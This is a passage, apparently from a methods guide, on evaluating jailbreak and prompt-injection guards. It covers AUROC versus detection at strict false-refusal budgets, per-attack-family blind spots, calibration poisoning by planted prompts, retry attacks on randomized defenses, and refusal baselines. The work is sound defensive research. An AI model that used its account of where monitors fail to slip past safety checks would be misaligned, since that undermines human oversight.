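After the first update, the probe would have blocked about 15 times as many harmless requests, and after the second it would have missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones. Yet the probes' AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 tests, so a developer who checked only AUROC after an update would not have noticed either problem.

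An update can shift all of the scores together, which changes the false-positive rate (FPR) at a fixed threshold without changing the ranking. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% FPR is about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the FPR to about 9%, and lowering every score by the same amount cuts it to about 0.04%. In 57 of the 63 cases with preregistered predictions, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5. They did so in 17 of the 22 cases where the FPR at least doubled or halved.

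Operators can check whether a model update has changed the FPR without needing new labels. They use the new model to score the benign prompts that set the threshold, then estimate the new FPR from the average and spread of the scores. In the first group of updates, this check caught 91.8% of the cases where the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and raised a false alarm in about 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of those large changes.

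Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored or new benign prompts brought the average FPR in that group back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The paper also describes a concurrent, anonymous study, which found that resetting the threshold on benign inputs works only if they come from the same population as the prompts used to validate the original threshold.

An operator can tell whether a change in FPR comes from the system or its users by running the current system on both a fixed set of stored prompts and a fresh, hand-checked sample of recent traffic. If the FPR on the stored prompts has moved, something in the system has changed, such as the model, the guard or the prompt format. If only the FPR on recent traffic has moved, the users or their requests have changed, and the operator needs a new calibration pool. Monitoring the flag rate alone is not enough, because a wave of attacks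 would also raise it.

Operators should therefore recalibrate after changing the system and whenever the service opens to a new country or kind of customer. Between those events, a regular check on recent traffic should be enough to catch gradual drift.

Automatic recalibration on live traffic is risky because attackers can send prompts too. One tested method sets the new model's threshold so that the same share of unlabelled traffic scores above it as under the old model. When 10 prompts in a 1,000-prompt sample were harmful ones planted for their high scores, the probes still caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts, but with 20 planted they caught less than 2%. An operator should therefore have people check the highest-scoring prompts before a new threshold takes effect.

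## ROC curves and detection at low false-positive rates

A threshold set on benign data gives a guard one operating point. To plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, an evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, from above the highest score to below the lowest, and plots the TPR against the FPR at each step. The curve starts at 0% on both axes, where the guard flags nothing, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everything.

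Suppose a guard gives four attacks scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless requests scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. As the threshold falls past 0.9 and 0.8, the TPR rises to 50% while the FPR stays at 0%. Below 0.7, the guard also flags a harmless request, so the FPR jumps to 20%. Lowering the threshold past 0.6 and 0.4 catches the other two attacks and raises the TPR to 100%. After that, flagging the remaining harmless requests only moves the curve to the right.

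The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.9. The curve's height is 50% over the first fifth of the horizontal axis and 100% over the rest, so the area is 0.1 + 0.8. Comparing pairs gives the same number, since the attack has the higher score in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless request. In general, AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless request, with a tie counting as half. A guard that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

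AUROC is popular because it needs no threshold and isn't affected by how common attacks are, but it depends on which items the evaluator counts as attacks. DonkeyRail, the text-similarity guard that Xiao tested, has an AUROC of 0.998 on a stored test set whose labels match the presence of one fixed phrase. Xiao also measured how well it ranked replies that actually passed an injected instruction on to other agents above legitimate replies. The AUROC for that task, pooled over two experiments, was 0.527, barely better than chance.

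### Why AUROC is a poor guide to strict budgets

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, weighted equally, so FPRs below 1% get only one hundredth of the weight. A guard that caught no jailbreaks at FPRs up to 1% and all of them at higher FPRs would have an AUROC of 0.99, yet it would be useless to a service that allows at most 1% false refusals.

The invented guards A and B from the earlier comparison of operating points show the same problem. At an FPR of 0.5%, A catches 60% of attacks and B catches 85%. Joining their four known points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.962 for A and 0.965 for B, so a 25-point gap at a realistic setting almost disappears in the AUROC. About 93% of each area comes from FPRs above 8%, where few services would run a guard.

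A detector with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer attacks at a low FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared a detector based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) with DeBERTa, a neural language model fine-tuned for the task. On one test set, made up of 339 prompt injections and 339 harmless prompts containing suspicious words, the word-frequency detector had the higher AUROC, 0.923 against 0.878. At an FPR of 1%, however, it caught 23.2% of the attacks, while DeBERTa caught 35.2%.

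The evidence for this reversal is suggestive but not firm. Akinrele and Gowda trained each detector on three splits of their data, and the standard deviation of the result at 1% FPR was 9 points for the word-frequency detector and 19 for DeBERTa. There were also only 339 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows just three false flags.

### Other ways to summarize the curve

The simplest alternative is to report the TPR at a stated FPR, such as 1%. An operator who can tolerate that FPR can use the result directly. However, this measure describes only one point on the ROC curve, which may depend on a handful of benign prompts. If two guards' curves cross, their ranking can reverse at a nearby FPR.

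Partial AUROC keeps only the part of the area below a chosen FPR. Dividing it by that FPR gives the average TPR over the range. Up to an FPR of 2%, this average is 62% for guard A and 82% for guard B, a difference that the full AUROC obscures. *LeakBoost* reports partial AUROC alongside the TPR at low FPRs, on the grounds that a summary over a range is more stable than a single point, and treats the full AUROC as supplementary. Partial AUROC also requires the evaluator to make an arbitrary choice about where the range ends.

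A logarithmic FPR axis makes the low-FPR part of the curve visible. On an ordinary axis 10 centimetres wide, all FPRs below 1% share one millimetre. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, they take up half the width. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) concludes that examining the log-scale curve is the best way to analyse an attack's performance. The number of benign prompts still limits how low an FPR can be measured. With 500 prompts, the smallest FPR above zero is 0.2%, so the curve is not meaningful below that point.

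Precision-recall curves plot precision against the share of attacks caught. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so these curves, unlike ROC curves, change with the proportion of attacks in the test set. At an FPR of 0.5%, guard B has a precision of 99.4% if half of all requests are attacks but only 1.7% if 1 in 10,000 are.

The area under a precision-recall curve also depends on the attack share. A guard that scores at random gets an area about equal to that share. Akinrele and Gowda's word-frequency detector had an area of 0.954 on a test set with 73% attacks and 0.908 on the harder set, which had 50%, while its AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.923. The prompts in the two sets differ too, but the attack share probably explains much of the disagreement between the two metrics.

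A paper can report high precision even when the FPR is high. Carlini and colleagues found that the precision and recall reported in earlier work on membership inference consistently corresponded to FPRs between 3% and 40%. A precision-recall curve is therefore useful mainly to an operator who knows roughly how common attacks are and recalculates the precision for that frequency.

### One attack family at 5.4% and 7.6%

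Tehabsim and colleagues show that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks. After finding that thresholds set on curated instructions don't transfer to real users, they set new ones on about 1,000 real prompts from ToxicChat, aiming for a 5% FPR. They measured detection separately for twelve families of jailbreak. One family, SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimized suffix. On Llama-2, the detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA but caught only 11.4% of the attacks.

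A reader who assumed that scores follow ordinary bell curves would expect much better. Suppose the harmless and attack scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the attack average is d standard deviations higher. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.942 gives d ≈ 2.22. A threshold with a 5% FPR is 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless average, which puts it 0.58 below the attack average. The guard would catch Φ(0.58), or about 72% of attacks.

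The actual scores are more tightly clustered than this. When Tehabsim and colleagues varied the threshold, MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. They measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts, so those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false flags. The scores of 443 of the 500 SAA attacks therefore fall in a narrow band that contains the scores of only 11 harmless prompts.

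If every attack in a family had exactly the same score, the guard would catch either all of them or none. The AUROC would be the share of harmless prompts below that score, so the FPR needed to catch the family would be 1 − AUROC. For SAA on Llama-2 this is 5.8%, just above the 5.4% at which the detector ran. The same calculation fits several of the paper's other results for SAA:

| Detector and model | AUROC on SAA | FPR needed if all SAA scores were equal | Realized FPR at the 5% budget | SAA attacks caught |
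|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Mistral | 0.981 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Linear probe, Mistral | 0.968 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 46.6% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 0.957 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 81.2% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 5.8% | 5.4% | 11.4% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 8.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Detection is near 0% when the realized FPR is far below the needed rate, near 100% when it is far above, and in between when the two are close. GradSafe on Vicuna caught 9.8% of SAA attacks at a 1% FPR limit and 29.8% at 5%, which suggests that its scores are less tightly bunched.

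The bunching more likely comes from the SAA prompts' shared template and similar suffixes than from the single harmful request that all the released prompts contain. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and on Llama-2, MTK's AUROC was 0.940 and it caught 11.2% of them, almost the same as before. When they removed the suffixes, the AUROC rose only to 0.979, but detection rose to 93.5%.

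When an attack family's scores are bunched, its TPR is very uncertain at any FPR near the bunch. The low TPR for MTK on Llama-2 could have been near 100% with a slightly different set of calibration prompts. The low result on Llama-3 is more reliable, because detecting the attacks would require more than twice the FPR. Partial AUROC is more stable because it changes gradually if the bunch moves. For a family bunched at an FPR of 5.8%, the average TPR is 0% over FPRs up to 5% and 42% over FPRs up to 10%.

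### Detection by attack family

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) on four models, for 16 detector-model pairs. In 11 pairs, at least one attack family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20% at the 5% budget. Without the SAA family, 9 pairs still had such a family, and in 8 of them it was Zulu, a set of translated requests.

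Here is MTK's detection at the 5% budget for five of the twelve families:

| Attack family | Llama-2: AUROC | Llama-2: TPR | Mistral: AUROC | Mistral: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% | 0.977 | 90.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935 | 57.0% | 0.943 | 60.8% |

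On Llama-2, MTK catches nearly seven times as many PAIR attacks as SAA attacks, even though its AUROC is slightly higher for SAA. SAA is easy to catch on Mistral and AutoDAN is hard, but the opposite is true on Llama-2.

The perfect score for SAA on Mistral is also partly luck. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts chosen by a random seed. Over 50 seeds, the detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The range was just as wide when Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference bank. The seed in MTK's release had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Their paper doesn't explain why, but a comparison that uses only this seed will tend to overstate MTK's performance. With every seed, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a TPR below 20%.

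At a 1% budget, all the detectors that use internal signals do poorly. The averages are over the twelve families on Llama-3, where one of these detectors had its best result. Windowed perplexity, which uses only the text, is included for contrast.

| Detector | Average AUROC | TPR at 5% budget | TPR at 1% budget | Realized FPR at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
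| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 1.0% |

MTK leads on AUROC and at the 5% budget, but at 1% the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK, with the fewest false flags of the five. Its average of 41.6% is the highest at this budget for any internal detector on any model. The low realized FPRs don't explain much of the shortfall, since the differences amount to two or three prompts out of 500. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect and, outside Llama-2, GradSafe.

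The realized FPRs are further apart on Vicuna. At the nominal 1% budget, MTK caught 36.9% and HiddenDetect caught 26.8%, but MTK flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts and HiddenDetect flagged 0.6%. MTK's 10-point lead might vanish at the same realized FPR.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A low TPR can have two causes that call for different remedies. One is a ranking failure, in which the guard doesn't score attacks above harmless requests. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 has an AUROC of 0.090 against SAA, so a random SAA attack scores below a random harmless prompt about 91% of the time. The linear probe on the same model has an AUROC of 0.586. Neither detected any SAA attacks at the 5% budget, and no acceptable threshold would help. The developer needs a different score or different training data.

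In a threshold failure, the guard scores the attacks above most harmless requests, but not above the few that set a strict threshold. MTK's results for SAA on Llama-2 and Llama-3 are threshold failures. An operator who can tolerate a higher FPR can catch these attacks by lowering the threshold. Otherwise, the developer has to identify which harmless prompts score highest and improve the guard on those.

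AUROC can't replace the TPR at the false-positive budget, but it is useful for diagnosis because it separates the two causes well. An evaluator who sees a TPR of 0% can check whether the AUROC is 0.5 or 0.95 before deciding what to fix.

### What an average over families hides

MTK's detection rate on Llama-2 averages 57.0% across attack families, but the rates for individual families range from 3.4% to 96.3%, so almost no attacker faces a 57% chance of being caught. The average also doesn't separate ranking failures from threshold failures, and it weights every family equally, although one has 19 prompts and six have 500.

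A change that raises a guard's average detection rate can make it worse against most attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and reset the threshold. On Vicuna, detection of SAA rose from 1.1% to 100% and the average over all twelve attack families rose from about 51.7% to 53.4%, but the average over the other eleven fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average over the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

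Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, report a similar gap for models that accept images as well as text. Their detector, LoD, flags inputs whose activations look unlike those of safe inputs. On the LLaVA model, it had an AUROC of 0.9645 against the MML attack but caught none of the MML attacks at an FPR of 1%. At a looser threshold, chosen to flag about 10% of a set of safe inputs, its F1 on the same attack was 0.955, which requires catching at least 91% of them. A reader who saw only the AUROC or the F1 would miss the detector's failure at 1% FPR.

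On another model, CogVLM, LoD caught 71.7% of attacks on average at an FPR of 1%, but none of the MML attacks. GradSafe averaged 17.6%, but it caught all of the MML attacks and almost no others. An operator choosing by the average would install LoD and miss every MML attack.

Even a detector with a poor average can fill this kind of gap. Windowed perplexity has an average AUROC of only 0.574 on Llama-2, but it caught every SAA attack at the 1% budget, while all four internal detectors caught none. That one family raises its average TPR to 17.1%, above MTK's 12.5%. Running windowed perplexity and MTK together might cover more families than either does alone, as long as both fit within one false-refusal budget.

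An evaluator should publish the TPR and number of prompts for every family, and point out the lowest TPR. An attacker who knows the guard will use whatever works best against it, so the lowest rate is closer than the average to what that attacker would face. But the lowest of twelve rates is also the one most likely to be low by chance, especially when it comes from a small family. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore count a family as a failure only if it has at least 50 prompts.

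### Uncertainty in a matched difference

Suppose guard A catches 75% of attacks and guard B catches 70% at the same false-refusal budget. The 5-point difference depends on which attacks and which benign prompts the evaluator happened to collect. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much it would vary:

1. Draw as many benign prompts as the calibration pool contains, at random and with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and others not at all. Draw the attacks separately in the same way.
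2. Set each guard's threshold again on the benign prompts just drawn, using the same budget and the same rule.
3. Calculate both guards' TPRs on the attacks just drawn, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing benign and attack data separately keeps their numbers constant. Liu does this for prompt-injection detectors, with 1,000 resamples.

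A comparison needs to score both guards on the same sample of attacks, because they tend to catch the same easy attacks and miss the same hard ones. Suppose the test has 400 attacks, of which A alone catches 30 and B alone catches 10. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 11 points for the difference in detection rate, so B could be better. Accounting for the guards' agreement on the other 360 attacks narrows the interval to about 2 to 8 points, which makes A's lead clear. Both intervals treat the thresholds as fixed for simplicity.

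Researchers outside jailbreak detection use the same method. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which compares language models as judges of AI agents, draws one sample for all five judges in each of 10,000 repetitions and calculates every difference between them on that sample. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies the method to whole trade-off curves, recalculating both curves on the same sample before subtracting one from the other.

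The second step is easy to leave out. If an evaluator kept MTK's threshold fixed and resampled only the attacks, the 95% interval for its 11.4% detection of SAA on Llama-2 would be about 9% to 14%. That interval leaves out uncertainty in the threshold. With some draws of the benign prompts, the threshold would fall below the bunched scores and MTK would detect almost the whole family, so an interval that allowed for this would be far wider. Finding the threshold again in each sample is not a new idea. *Estimating the Operating Characteristics of Ensemble Methods* (2017) describes earlier unpublished work by Gamst and Goldschmidt that did this for a given FPR. A fixed threshold is appropriate for estimating how one finished system, with its threshold already set, will perform on new attacks.

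Here too, related prompts need to be resampled as whole groups, as Xiao did with templates. The 500 released SAA prompts share one request, so resampling them individually treats minor variations as independent evidence. At a false-positive rate as low as 1%, only about five of 500 benign scores determine the threshold, and no resample can contain a score higher than the highest one collected. The resulting interval is unreliable, so the evaluator needs more benign data.

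If a guard catches none or all of the attacks, every bootstrap resample gives the same detection rate, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. *trajectory-judge* uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval instead. For a guard that catches 0 of 500 independent attacks, that interval runs from 0% to about 0.7%.

None of these intervals accounts for types of attack missing from the test, as Tehabsim and colleagues point out. They also leave out differences between training runs or random seeds, which were large for both MTK and DeBERTa. Comparing two methods, and not just two trained guards, therefore requires repeating the whole comparison with several trained versions of each method.

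### Error rates that no threshold produces

A published ROC curve or error rate can also be wrong because of the software that calculated it. For example, in November 2026 Xiao found interpolated error rates in DonkeyRail's published results. When the threshold of interest, 0.5, wasn't among those stored with the ROC curve, the software estimated the error rates by linear interpolation between the stored thresholds on either side.

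This failed badly for one of the 21 configurations, a decision stump. A stump applies a single yes-or-no test to the text, in this case whether a measure of word overlap exceeds a threshold, so it can give only two scores. Its only possible operating points are flagging nothing, flagging the texts with the higher score, and flagging everything.

At a threshold of 0.5, the stump flags the texts with the higher score, including 23 of 1,500 harmless texts (an FPR of 1.5%) and 1,491 of 1,495 texts labelled as attacks. The software reported an FPR of 50.0%, roughly halfway between 1.5% and 100%. An evaluator who trusted that number would have rejected a guard that meets a 2% FPR limit, and one who matched another guard to that rate would have let it flag half of all harmless texts.

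Smaller errors of this kind are harder to notice. For the configuration that combines three similarity measures, the software reported an FPR of 2.16%, but counting the flags gives 29 of 1,500, or 1.93%. With a 2% budget, this error turns a pass into a fail. The AUROC was correct throughout because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Linear interpolation between two neighbouring points on an ROC curve is legitimate because it describes a guard that chooses between the two thresholds at random. A system could run that way, though it would have the same weakness against jailbreaks as random tie-breaking. Interpolating between the threshold values themselves doesn't generally correspond to any guard.

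## Defenses without an adjustable score, and Pareto frontiers

A guard that scores each request can run at almost any false-refusal rate, so an evaluator can plot its whole ROC curve. Many defenses, such as rewritten system prompts, safety-trained models and judges that answer only yes or no, produce no score. Each has one false-refusal rate and one attack success rate (ASR), so it appears as a single point on a chart.

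Suppose a system prompt refuses 4% of benign requests and lets 30% of attacks succeed, while a safety-trained model refuses 9% and lets 20% succeed. Neither is better on both measures, and neither has a threshold that an evaluator could adjust to match the refusal rates. The evaluator can look for another setting to vary, or calculate how much of the difference in attack success could be achieved by refusing extra requests at random.

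### Finding a setting to vary

| Setting | Cost of each new point | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a guard's verdict | Almost nothing after one run of the guard | Scores may crowd at 0 and 1 |
| Votes needed to flag a request | One guard call per vote | Five votes give only five thresholds |
| Steering strength | New answers to every test prompt | Refusals may not rise steadily |
| Mix of training data | A new training run | A small change can move refusals a long way |
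| Number of filtering passes | Extra model calls on every request | Whole numbers only |

An adjustable setting is easiest to get when the guard is a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes the verdict, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe" gives a score between 0 and 1.

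Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who measured refusals on Gemini, used this method on five guards in *Blind, Not Weak*. They already had the unprotected model's answer to every attack and a judge's verdict on each answer, so they needed to run only the guards. At any threshold, an attack succeeds if the guard passes it and the stored answer was judged harmful. At the threshold that blocks nothing, the calculated ASR for all five guards exactly matched the undefended rate of 89%. At 0.5, the calculated rates were within 2 points of those measured on the complete systems.

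This shortcut needs a separate guard and access to its probabilities, which hosted models often hide. A system prompt changes the model's answers, so stored answers can't be reused. An evaluator could measure the probability that an answer opens with a refusal and block requests above some threshold, but that adds a new guard rather than adjusting the original defense.

### Reasoning guards

Verdict probabilities are of little use if nearly all of them are 0 or 1. A reasoning guard writes out an analysis before its verdict, and that analysis usually determines the verdict before the guard states it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard for models that accept images, were at 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

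Tied scores explain the loss of recall, as they did for the phishing detectors with few distinct scores. If 5% of harmless requests all get the top score of 1, a threshold flags either all of them or none, so no useful threshold can flag 1% or fewer of the harmless requests. GuardReasoner kept a little recall, presumably because not all of its top scores were equal.

Na compared the reasoning guard with ResponseGuard, Na's own smaller guard, which reads a score directly from the model's activations and writes no analysis. ResponseGuard's scores spread across the range, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% FPR, so its advantage at that budget is unknown. The experiment covers only one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks.

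Other work suggests that the problem isn't limited to this guard. Na cites Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) for the same loss of resolution near strict thresholds. According to the subtitle of their paper, *Reasoning's Razor*, reasoning "Improves Accuracy but Can Hurt Recall at Critical Operating Points" in detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues swept thresholds on the larger GuardReasoner-VL-7B. Even when they allowed it to refuse up to 60% of borderline prompts, they found only one threshold that had any effect, and it lowered the ASR from 89% to 88%.

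A possible remedy is to run the guard five times with some randomness and flag a request if at least k runs classify it as harmful. Varying k from one to five gives five thresholds but takes five times the compute of a single run. In their phishing experiment, Bista and colleagues got many more distinct scores by averaging three runs of GPT-4o.

Voting across repeated runs gives control over the FPR only when the runs disagree. Na resampled the reasoning guard's analysis five times and found that two runs gave different verdicts on 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of images. If runs are independent, five votes can split on at most 2.5 times as many items as two votes, which is about 6% of the text. Flagging an item if any run flags it and flagging it only if all five do would therefore give the same verdict on at least 93% of text items, so an operator would get almost no control over the FPR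 from five runs.

### Steering, training data and extra passes

Some defenses alter a model's activations as it writes, and a developer can vary the strength of the change. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, track how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text, compared with the spread while it was reading the prompt. If the spread stays wider, their method shrinks or reverses the update that one layer makes to the activations. A parameter called β sets how strongly it does so. They tried four values on Llama-3.1-8B, with the other settings fixed:

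| β | ASR | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

A β of 9 is best on both measures, and stronger steering makes both worse, so these settings don't show a trade-off. However, the refusal rates differ by at most three of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Raising the number of recent tokens the method modifies from 8 to 128 increased refusals from 1.2% to 15.6% and didn't stop more attacks.

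Steering can change the answer to any prompt, in either direction, whereas raising a guard's threshold only removes flags. On Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.85% of attack prompts that had succeeded against the undefended model, but another 8.62% succeeded only with TERM running. An evaluator therefore can't just adjust the strength until the false-refusal rate meets the budget. They have to generate and judge answers to every prompt at many settings, then choose a setting using data they won't use for the final test.

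Varying the training data gives even fewer points. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) compares its defense with ordinary fine-tuning at two mixes labelled 5/95 and 30/70, which appear to be the percentages of refusals and other answers in the training data. It measures false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Qwen2.5-7B refused 38.8% of these prompts after fine-tuning on the 5/95 mix and 98.5% after the 30/70 mix. Reaching a false-refusal rate between those two would require training more models. Gemma-2-9B refused 89.0% even with the 5/95 mix.

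The number of filtering passes is also a coarse setting. Zhang and colleagues built a step that restates disguised requests in plain language, then screened either the restated request alone or both the original and restated versions. With WildGuard as the filter, the system refused 62.3% of borderline prompts when it screened only the restated version and 83.3% when it screened both. They also tried blocking a request only if WildGuard flagged both versions. This can't give a refusal rate between 62.3% and 83.3%, because it blocks a subset of what screening the restated version alone blocks.

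Rewording the instructions also changes the results, but not predictably. Zhang and colleagues wrote three versions of the restating instructions with the same meaning. With these versions, the system refused 63.5%, 78.5% and 75.5% of borderline prompts, and the ASRs were 45%, 28% and 39%, respectively. A developer who needed a refusal rate of 70% would have to keep writing and testing new versions.

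### Random refusal as a baseline

When a defense has no usable setting, an evaluator can still calculate how a competing defense would perform if it refused more requests at random. If the competing defense refuses a share f of benign requests and lets a share s of attacks succeed, the evaluator can add a rule that refuses a share q of all requests at random.

The system refuses a benign request if the rival would have refused it, or if the rival would have answered it and the random rule steps in. Its new false refusal rate is

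f′ = f + (1 − f)q.

An attack succeeds only if it would have succeeded before and the random rule lets it through, so the new ASR is

s′ = (1 − q)s.

Since 1 − f′ = (1 − f)(1 − q), the evaluator can eliminate q:

s′ = s(1 − f′)/(1 − f).

Refusing additional requests at random moves the rival defense along a straight line on a chart of attack success rate (ASR) against false refusals, from its original point to the point where the system refuses everything and no attack succeeds. If another defense falls on or above that line, there is no evidence that it distinguishes attacks from benign requests better than the rival does.

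Suppose a defense refuses 2% of benign requests and has an ASR of 60%. Random refusal with q = 10% raises its false refusal rate to 11.8% and lowers its ASR to 54%. A second defense with a 12% false refusal rate and a 50% ASR seems 10 points better at stopping attacks, but it beats random refusal by only about 4 points. In the opening example, random refusal would move the system prompt from a 4% false refusal rate and a 30% ASR to 9% and 28.4%. The trained model's 20% ASR is well below that, so it is more selective, though this doesn't show which defense would be better at a 4% false refusal rate.

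ASGuard's results look different when compared with the baseline. Park and colleagues designed ASGuard to fix one weakness, a jailbreak that rewords requests in the past tense. They identify the attention heads involved, train scaling factors that weaken them, fine-tune the model with the factors in place, and then remove the factors. The table's last column gives the ASR the undefended model would have if it refused enough requests at random to match ASGuard's refusal rate.

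| Model | Undefended: refusals, ASR | ASGuard: refusals, ASR | Undefended plus random refusal: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9%, 42% | 66.8%, 8% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9%, 51% | 70.5%, 8% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5%, 38% | 88.0%, 19% | 15.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 43.5%, 28% | 69.2%, 9% | 15.3% |

ASGuard lowers the ASR on Qwen by 43 points, but random refusal at the same rate would lower it by about 34. On Gemma, ASGuard does no better than random refusal. ASGuard's advantage on Qwen is smaller still against RepBend, another defense, which refuses 12.2% of the borderline prompts and has an ASR of 30%. Adding random refusals to RepBend until it matched ASGuard's refusal rate would lower its ASR to about 10%, compared with ASGuard's 8%.

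ASGuard can still be useful, because the refusal rates come from borderline prompts. A random rule that matched ASGuard on Gemma would refuse 59% of the ordinary requests that the model now answers. ASGuard probably refuses few of these, since it left Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unchanged at 72.2%. The table shows only that ASGuard is poor at separating attacks from harmless requests that resemble them. The calculation also assumes one attempt per attack. If the published rates count the best of several tries, random refusal would lower them by less, and ASGuard would compare better.

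### Mixing two defenses

Random refusal is a special case of mixing. If a system sends a share w of requests to defense A and the rest to defense B, chosen at random, its error rates are averages of theirs:

f = w·f_A + (1 − w)·f_B and s = w·s_A + (1 − w)·s_B.

As w goes from 0 to 1, the system moves along the straight line between the two dots, so an evaluator can compare a rival with a mixture of A and B at any false refusal rate between theirs. Suppose A refuses 2% of benign requests with an ASR of 40%, and B refuses 10% with an ASR of 16%. A rival that refuses 6% with an ASR of 30% has a lower ASR than A and refuses fewer benign requests than B, so neither defense alone beats it on both measures. But an operator could mix A and B equally to get a 6% false refusal rate and a 28% ASR, which is slightly better than the rival.

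The mixture keeps that advantage only if each attacker gets one try. Suppose 12% of attacks beat both A and B, 28% beat only A and 4% beat only B, which gives the ASRs above. An attacker who sends the same prompt K times gets a new random choice each time. Attacks that beat both defenses always succeed, and those that beat only one succeed unless every try goes to the other. The ASR is

12% + 32% × (1 − 0.5^K).

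The mixture's ASR is 28% after one try, 36% after two and 43% after five. After five tries, its ASR is higher than that of A alone, which stays at 40%, and it refuses three times as many benign requests as A. Retries also remove most of the benefit of random refusal. A defense with an ASR of 60% that refuses another 10% of requests at random has an ASR of 54% after one try and 59.4% after two.

An operator could make the choice of defense depend on the text of the request, so that resending the same request changes nothing, but an attacker can alter a word to get a new random choice. Tying the choice to the user's account only pushes attackers to open more accounts. Mixing defenses at random is therefore useful for interpreting single-attempt results but is a poor way to run a real system. If a benchmark allows several tries, the evaluator should calculate the random baseline for the same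 number of tries.

### Pareto frontiers of single dots

One defense dominates another if it is at least as good on both ASR and false refusals and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of defenses that no other defense dominates. Researchers like it because they don't have to decide how many false refusals to accept for each attack stopped.

Early benchmarks collected too little benign data to draw a frontier precisely. JailbreakBench, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, paired 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on similar topics so that evaluators could check whether a defense refused too much. With 100 benign prompts, evaluators can identify a defense that refuses nearly everything, but a defense that refuses 5 of them could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

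Being on the frontier can mean very little. In Park and colleagues' results for Llama, nine of the ten models compared, including the undefended one, are on the frontier for ASR and refusals of borderline prompts. Among these nine, a higher refusal rate always comes with a lower ASR. Park and colleagues describe ASGuard's balance of safety and utility as Pareto-optimal, and on these two measures it is on the frontier for all four models. That includes Gemma, where it did no better than random refusal, because the frontier includes only the individual points and not the lines between them.

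A frontier also depends on what the evaluator measures. On Gemma, the model fine-tuned with the 5/95 mix refused 89.0% of borderline prompts, one point more than ASGuard, and stopped every attack. On a chart of those two measures, it would look far better than ASGuard, but its MMLU score fell from 72.2% to 43.1%.

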